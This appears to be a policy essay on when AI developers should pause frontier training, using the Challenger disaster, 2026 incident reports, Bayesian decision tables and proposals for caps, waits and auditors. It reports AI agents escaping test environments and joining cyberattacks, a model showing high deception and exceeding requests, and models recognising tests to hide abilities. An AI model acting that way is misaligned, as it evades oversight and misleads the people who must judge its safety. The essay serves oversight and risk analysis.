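In a research brief also called *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn and colleagues argue from their results that simpler, more transparent rules would work better. This advice is hard to follow in AI because a simple measure such as pretraining loss misses too much, while a more relevant one, such as Anthropic's threshold, depends heavily on judgment.

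### Engineers and managers at NASA

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

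NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was about 39 percent if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right.

The way NASA judged warning signs partly explains this. Feynman found that the standards for certifying a shuttle as ready to fly often loosened gradually, and that people accepted a risk again because it had done no harm on earlier flights. Rubber seals of the kind that failed on Challenger had been damaged before. On one earlier flight, hot gas had burned into a seal to a third of its radius. Because tests showed that a seal would fail only when cut a full radius deep, officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to burn at all. The damage showed that something was happening that nobody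 understood, so officials could not use it to measure safety.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, people at NASA and its contractor mostly followed their own procedures, but they compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, so each step was small. She rejected the explanation that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. If Vaughan is right, removing bad incentives isn't enough to protect a developer, because sincere people also get used to warnings.

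Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied a related habit in experiments on near misses. In one, people rated the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager's decisions were always the same, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. People rated the manager about the same after a lucky escape as after a success. In another, people steering an imaginary Mars rover were more willing to drive on through a storm if they knew that earlier missions had come through safely, even though the stated chance of damage was the same. The missions were invented and the participants had nothing at stake, so the experiments are better evidence that the habit exists than of how strong it is in a real organization.

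An AI developer has even less reason than NASA to be reassured by past near misses. The shuttle changed little from one flight to the next, but each new model can do things its predecessor could not. A failure that did no serious harm because the model was too weak may do serious harm when it recurs in the next model.

### What an incident reveals

AI companies had many such warnings in 2026. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then acknowledged dozens more incidents, including cyberattacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. For two months, it reported no incidents from after July 20. Then, on September 20, an agent that should have had no internet access found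 a way to send questions to a public chatbot.

Dozens of incidents before a company's first major response could equally be a sign of normalization, in which staff get used to warnings, or of poor monitoring, in which staff never see them. OpenAI's account gives some support to the second explanation, because its monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The company could find out which explanation is right by checking its records for what staff knew at the time. If staff had noticed the earlier incidents and carried on as before, new monitoring tools would not fix the problem.

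An incident can be evidence about a model's abilities, about the safeguards, or about neither. For a model to cause harm outside its test environment, it has to be able to, it has to try, and the safeguards have to fail to stop it. The July attack was evidence about all three. The agents defeated real isolation measures and broke into another company's systems, which takes skill, but OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The September incident, by OpenAI's account, exposed a gap in its network restrictions. It is mainly evidence about the safeguards, because sending questions to a chatbot is not a dangerous skill, although the agent did need some ingenuity to find the gap. Sometimes the cause is a clerical mistake, such as an employee giving an agent the wrong permissions, and then a single incident provides almost no evidence about how close the model is to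 danger.

People can also easily blame the wrong model for an incident. OpenAI pointed out in August that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The attack justified tighter security for every model, but rating Astra Critical had to be based on Astra's own tests.

Replaying an incident in a sealed copy of the original environment would help to separate the causes:

| Replay | If it happens again | If it doesn't |
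|---|---|---|
| An older model in the same environment | The weakness is probably in the safeguards | The newer model may have a new ability or be more willing to try |
| The same model, many times | The behavior is common, and the repeats show how common | The original run was unusual, or the model has recognized the replay as a test |
| The same model after repairs | The repairs are inadequate | That route is closed, though others may be open |

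A developer can misread its position if it counts incidents without accounting for the number of runs. If an agent escapes in one of every 100,000 runs, a developer that does a million runs a month will have about ten escapes a month. If it expands to ten million runs a month, it will have about a hundred, even though neither the models nor the safeguards have changed. A developer that saw only the rising count might conclude that its models were becoming more dangerous.

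Quiet periods are misleading in the same way. OpenAI had paused or restricted much of its riskiest work for part of the two months before September 20, so fewer agents had the opportunity to escape. Even after a million runs without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million. A period can also seem quiet because the company hasn't found an incident that occurred. Kahn reports that the research group Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. Kahn also reports that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

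### When companies stopped anyway

Commercial pressure does not always win, as developers' actions in the second half of 2026 show. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August. OpenAI thereby accepted the consequences of crossing its highest threshold before it had proof that Astra had crossed it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources into safety.

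OpenAI's response in September is stronger evidence against complacency. Although the agent that reached a chatbot had done little known harm, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models while it repaired and retested its controls, and did not resume until October 1. A company that had learned to treat near misses as successes would have fixed the gap in its controls and kept the models running. The episode is also evidence that OpenAI had trusted its August improvements too much.

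Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. It was more capable than earlier models but worse than its predecessor in these two respects, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

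This was a finding about behavior, so it isn't direct evidence that OpenAI would be equally frank about a dangerous ability. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so the company had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back. But a dangerous ability is often a selling point. A model that can break into a hardened browser can also find flaws for the browser's maker. That makes evidence of a dangerous ability much more tempting to explain away than evidence of dishonesty.

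Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. VandeHei and Allen report that in November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models and delayed pretraining its next one by six weeks. At twice the old pace of progress, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a couple of years before.

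Some of these pauses were less of a sacrifice than they seem. In August, OpenAI's researchers soon found other work for most of the chips that the restrictions on Astra had left idle. In September, Siddiqui reports, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that short of computing power has other uses for chips it isn't using for training. Most of the pauses also came after the Hugging Face attack had become public, when carrying on as before would have had its own downsides. These pauses show that developers will stop after visible trouble. It is less clear whether a developer would stop for as long over a worrying test result that nobody outside the company knew about. Astra's rating in August is the closest case so far.

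Insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI disagree openly about how serious the risks are. Mills found that some thought researchers could work out how to control the most advanced models, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that their leaders would put profit first. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

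People who talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so the article can't show how common these views are. The disagreement is still encouraging, because an organization that has fully normalized its warnings has few people left who find them alarming. The split also differs from NASA's in that shuttle managers were publicly confident, while Amodei and Altman have been warning about their own technology for months.

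Dissent protects a company only if it can change a decision. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the contractor that built the booster rockets argued against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. A developer could look for the same divide by asking its engineers and its executives, before the two groups confer, how likely they think it is that the best internal model has crossed a given threshold. Repeating the question with each new model would show whether the two groups' estimates were diverging.

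## How should a developer decide when the signals are uncertain or disagree?

Once engineers and executives have written down how likely they think it is that the model has crossed the threshold, the developer has to decide whether to pause. The estimates will rarely be close to 0 or 100 percent, and a developer that waits for certainty will usually act too late. The decision depends on how likely a crossing is and on how much worse it would be to miss one than to pause unnecessarily.

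### A worked decision

Suppose staff think there is a 30 percent chance that their best internal model has crossed a threshold, and they run a dangerous-capability test. If the model has crossed the threshold, the test still finds nothing 40 percent of the time, perhaps because of weak elicitation. If the model hasn't crossed it, the test finds nothing 90 percent of the time.

This time the test finds nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

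P(crossed | nothing found) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16

Out of 100 such models, 30 would have crossed the threshold. The test would miss 12 of them and find nothing in 63 of the other 70. So 12 of the 75 models with a clean result, or 16 percent, would be over the threshold. An alarm would have raised the probability to 72 percent.

Suppose that if the model has crossed the threshold, pausing would prevent 20 times as much harm as a needless pause would cause. Pausing is then the better choice if 20 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of a crossing. This means the developer should pause whenever *p* is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. At 16 percent the developer should pause, even though the test found nothing and the model is probably below the threshold.

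The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Chance of a crossing after a clean result | Pause if the chance is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16% | 4.8% | Pause |
| Staff start at 10% | 4.7% | 4.8% | Carry on, just |
| The test misses only 5% of crossings | 2.3% | 4.8% | Carry on |
| A missed crossing costs 5 times a needless pause | 16% | 16.7% | Carry on, just |
| A missed crossing costs 100 times a needless pause | 16% | 1% | Pause |
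| A pause prevents only half the harm | 16% | 9.1% | Pause |

Nobody can reliably measure how bad a catastrophe would be, but the decision often doesn't require it. In the original case, pausing is right if a catastrophe would be more than 5.25 times as bad as a pause, so people who disagree about whether it would be 10 or 1,000 times as bad can still agree to pause. The decision also depends heavily on how good the test is. If the initial probability of a crossing is 30 percent and a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as a pause, a clean result justifies continuing only if the test detects about nine in ten crossings.

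A developer can also take measures short of a pause. If tighter monitoring costs a tenth as much as a pause and prevents half as much harm, it is worth adding whenever the chance of a crossing is above about 1 percent. A developer can therefore set several action points in advance, with cheap precautions at low probabilities and expensive ones at higher probabilities.

### Several tests with the same flaw

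Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the developer runs three tests that each miss 40 percent of models over the threshold, and all three find nothing. For simplicity, assume that any false alarms have a common cause, so a model below the threshold still has a 90 percent chance of passing all three. If the misses are independent, a model over the threshold passes all three only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4³). The chance that the model is over the threshold falls from 30 percent to 3 percent, and the developer can continue.

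But suppose a model over the threshold has a 30 percent chance of recognizing all three tests and hiding its ability. When it doesn't hide, each test misses it one time in seven. Each test still misses 40 percent of crossings (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7), so the people running them see no difference. But all three now miss the same crossing about 30 percent of the time. One clean result lowers the chance of a crossing to 16 percent, and three lower it only to 12.6 percent. A hundred more tests of the same kind couldn't bring it below 12.5 percent.

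A developer in this position should look for evidence with a different weakness, such as records of what the model does in ordinary work or a trial that measures how much it helps people. Overlapping evidence should also count for less when it is alarming. If two capability indices share most of their benchmarks and both start rising faster, the developer learns little more from both than it would from one.

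### Choosing a rule in advance

When a result comes in, companies usually follow a rule, written or unwritten, about which signals are enough to act on, rather than calculating like this. For example, a company might have three independent indicators, each of which misses 40 percent of crossings and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time. The last two columns give the average harm from each rule's mistakes, measured in needless pauses, with a missed crossing again counted as 20 needless pauses.

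| Pause when | Misses a crossing | Pauses needlessly | Average cost, 30% prior | Average cost, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator gives an alarm | 6% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Two of the three do | 35% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.10 |
| All three do | 78% | 0.1% | 4.70 | 0.16 |

Requiring signals to agree before acting mostly produces missed warnings. When the prior probability of a crossing is 30 percent, acting on any single alarm has by far the lowest expected loss of the three rules. When the prior is 1 percent, one alarm out of three leaves the probability at only 1.2 percent, so it makes sense to wait for a second. A company that began by requiring agreement when its models were clearly far from danger should therefore drop that requirement as they get closer. It may not notice the need to change, because the old rule will have worked well until then.

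The tests also reduce the expected loss only modestly. With a 30 percent prior, pausing without looking at any indicator would have an expected loss of 0.70, compared with 0.57 when using the tests. If the indicators shared the flaw described above, pausing regardless would have a lower expected loss than waiting for any one of them to give a warning.

Another rule is to act whenever the developer can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic used this rule for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI used it for Astra. It leads to false alarms, and taken literally it would always require action, because nobody can rule out a crossing completely. The rule therefore needs a cutoff, such as a 5 percent chance of a crossing. Its great advantage is that it gives companies a reason to build better tests, since a company with weak tests has to pay for precautions that better tests might show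 to be unnecessary. A rule that requires proof of a crossing creates the opposite incentive, because weak tests let the company avoid that expense.

A developer can also act on the rate of progress, as Anthropic's threshold for AI research does. This gives warning before a model is dangerous, but it misses a model line that approaches danger at a steady pace, and noise can cause false alarms. Epoch AI's score for Fable 5, for example, has a standard error of about 2 points. Suppose a lab's models gain 15 points a year, and the lab compares two scores with that standard error, taken three months apart. Its pace will appear to have at least doubled about 9 percent of the time. If its pace really had doubled, a lab that used doubling as its trigger would miss the change half the time. With scores taken six months apart, false alarms fall to less than 1 percent, but the warning comes three months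 later. The rate of progress is most useful for deciding how often to test and how early to start on safeguards, and less useful as the only trigger for a pause.

### Limits that every developer would share

These calculations assume that one party bears all the losses. But a company bears the losses from its own pause, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. If the company counts only a tenth of that harm as its own loss, the ratio of catastrophe losses to pause losses falls from 20 to 2, and pausing is worthwhile for the company only if the risk is above 33 percent. At 16 percent, it would continue even though the public would want it to stop. Competition widens this gap, but a company loses less ground by pausing if its rivals pause at the same point.

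In November 2026, OpenAI proposed such a common stopping point. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a series of limits, measured by perplexity (pretraining loss in another form) among other things. Developers would promise to stay below each one until methods for understanding and monitoring AI had passed a specific milestone. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

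Tying the limit to monitoring is the best part of this plan, because how capable models may become then depends on how good the safeguards are. AISI found in December that models were getting harder to monitor, so the limit, if applied honestly, might already be in force. But Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Until those details are settled, a company can support the plan without changing what it does.

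Kaplan replied for Anthropic that he was eager to work on shared measures, and that the aim should be to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He prefers several measures, with outside evaluators, to a limit on loss. Besides the technical gaps in a loss limit, he worries about what it would encourage. Two of his concerns, in Lorica's summary, are that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

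Using several measures catches some dangers that a single measure would miss, but the company again has to decide how to combine them. Adding measures weakens the limit if the company may proceed until all of them indicate danger, but if it must stop when any one does, the limit becomes stricter and more likely to stop a harmless model.

### How much would a limit on loss slow things down?

Some data support Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, as measured by perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52 percent as fast as the record for open-weight reasoning models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture.

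If the same held at the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the pace. If the normal pace is 14 points a year, a danger 15 points away would then arrive in about two years instead of one. Ivanov warns that the result may well not carry over, especially once a cap leaves later training as the only way to improve. Companies would then put more chips and people into that training, so progress under a cap could easily be faster than these figures imply.

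The AI Futures Project supports the cap anyway. Larsen and colleagues analyzed a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, and concluded that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They don't see the difficulty of comparing companies as a major problem, because a third party could build a shared set of texts and test everyone's models on it. But they want an adjudicator, which Pachocki's proposal lacks.

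Their main worry is overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but not yet used. Suppose a cap holds for six months while researchers keep finding better methods. When the cap ends, the first new training run could bring most of the six months' gains at once, or about 7 points at the usual pace. A company whose early warning threshold is 5 points below the danger level could pass both in that run without any warning. Somebody might also steal or leak the unused methods in the meantime.

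Larsen and colleagues note that almost every kind of slowdown creates some overhang, or unused progress, and that this makes a cap harmful only if the later rush outweighs the time gained. That is a fair reply, but it means that how the cap ends matters as much as the cap itself. A developer could lift the cap in steps of less than 5 points and test at each step. Larsen and colleagues would also like companies to limit research on pretraining methods, so that less overhang builds up.

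*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how much computing power companies use for research instead of what their models can do. Each company would log all its computing work in chip-hours and publish the share used to make models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. If research speed is proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula, this cut would slow research to about 58 percent of its old pace. That is in the same range as Ivanov's estimate for a loss cap, but the cut would also slow work on reinforcement learning, which a loss cap does not affect.

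It is difficult to decide what counts as capabilities research, since a company could relabel it as safety work. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a deliberately broad definition, because they consider it much more acceptable to count harmless work as capabilities research than to miss real capabilities research. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because they think companies should be free to use the rest of their chips for safety and for serving the public.

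### A wait before the next model

Under Amodei's plan, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), the wait would be mandatory and a regulator could extend it. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days, during which it may still use the new model for safety research if it considers the model safe enough for internal use.

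The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

Suppose a company produces a stronger model every 120 days. A 14-day wait lengthens that cycle by at most 12 percent, and a 90-day wait by at most 75 percent. The true effect is smaller because the previous model keeps helping during the wait. If self-improvement later shrank the cycle to 14 days, the same waits would stretch it to 28 and 104 days. A fixed wait therefore slows progress much more in a runaway than at today's pace. It also sets a minimum length for each cycle, and Ord argued that growth can't head toward infinity unless the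 cycle length approaches zero.

The plan has a loophole because a company can keep improving one model through further training. A rule that applies only to new models would need to specify how large an improvement restarts the clock.

A wait is also useful only if people can finish an assessment and act on the findings before it ends. METR's usual pre-release check takes ten working days, which would use up Anthropic's two-week wait and leave no time to act on the findings. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 60.

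Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 when the only safe course is to stop. On Häggström's optimistic assumption that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half.

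In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks even that would be far too little. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The United States is not nearly that many years ahead of China, so a slowdown would need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an agreement, and resume slowly if talks failed. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely.

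The two disagree mainly about how much good a unilateral pause does. If a rival would cause the same harm a few months later, a pause prevents little harm, and the probability of harm needed to justify it goes up. If a pause makes an agreement with China more likely, it prevents much more. Even good test results from a single developer can't settle this disagreement.

### Are such limits premature, or self-serving?

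People who find these limits premature usually assume a lower probability of a crossing or greater harm from delay. If the probability is 1 percent and a crossing would do 20 times as much harm as a pause, pausing is a mistake. Delay also harms people if AI would have helped cure their diseases sooner. This is a reasonable objection to any particular pause, but it supports better measurement more than it supports having no limits, because at that ratio pausing becomes the better choice once the probability passes 5 percent.

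In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as something measurable, is just what intelligence tests test. The objection counts against OpenAI's description of perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ, and against the idea of capping how much smarter than people AI can be. It counts less against using loss as one warning sign, because a limit on loss only has to track danger well enough to be worth following. A doctor can likewise act on a fever without believing that temperature measures health.

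The charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss. David Sacks objects that Anthropic's proposed rules could catch smaller developers because they would begin to apply at 10^25 operations of computing power. Radar Digital notes that the company's June framework would cover only developers that also have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending, which would exempt most small firms.

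A wait of the same length for everyone can also benefit the leading company, because it leaves the order of the companies unchanged. A cap on a score hurts the leader most, because its rivals can catch up while it stands still. Anthropic, which Karpf described in September as winning the race, proposed the wait. That doesn't establish its motives, but it is a good reason for somebody else to set the length.

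### Who should hold the decision?

A developer knows its own models best and can act the same day. But it bears only part of the harm if it misses the point at which its models become dangerous, so even an honest company will tend to set its threshold for acting too high. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. In September 2026, several leading companies committed to having them, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. They can see internal models and unredacted records while there is still time to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety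 claims, which the evaluators try to verify or disprove and report on publicly. Testing specific claims is better than asking for a general opinion, because a company can't easily describe a disproved claim as a difference in emphasis.

Auditors check the whole company against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance, according to how much an audit relies on what the company chooses to provide. It describes the lowest level as the best existing practice as of January 2026, and recommends the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

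Two of their recommendations address problems that Anthropic's case exposed. The first is that auditors should be able to choose their own measures, so that a company can't pick the method that gives the most reassuring number. The second is that every conclusion should come with the conditions under which it holds, and should lapse when they no longer do. A finding of low risk for July's models would then expire when a stronger model arrived, and nobody could still cite it in October.

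Auditors have incentives too, since those paid by the company may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. Several of them work for organizations that, like Apollo, test AI models, so they could gain from more auditing. But their case doesn't depend on trusting them, because the accounting profession had the same problem and adopted similar remedies.

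Evaluators and auditors can establish facts, but only governments have the authority to decide how much risk the public should accept and to bind every company in a country. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organizations they license. He would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. But governments are slower than companies and often lack the technical staff to judge a disputed result, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors.

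A government should set the action point and the penalties in advance, outsiders with full access should estimate the probability, and the developer should remain free to stop at any time. Because a missed crossing is much worse than a short pause, either the developer or its evaluators should be able to stop a training run alone, but both should have to agree before it resumes. If they judge independently, and each catches 60 percent of crossings and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time, together they would catch 84 percent of crossings and stop needlessly 19 percent of the time.

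A company can limit the disruption from those extra stops by having each one lapse after two weeks unless the evaluators give the board written reasons for it. It could do this without a law by writing the rule into its contract with the evaluators before the next frontier run begins, when neither side knows whose judgment the rule will overturn.
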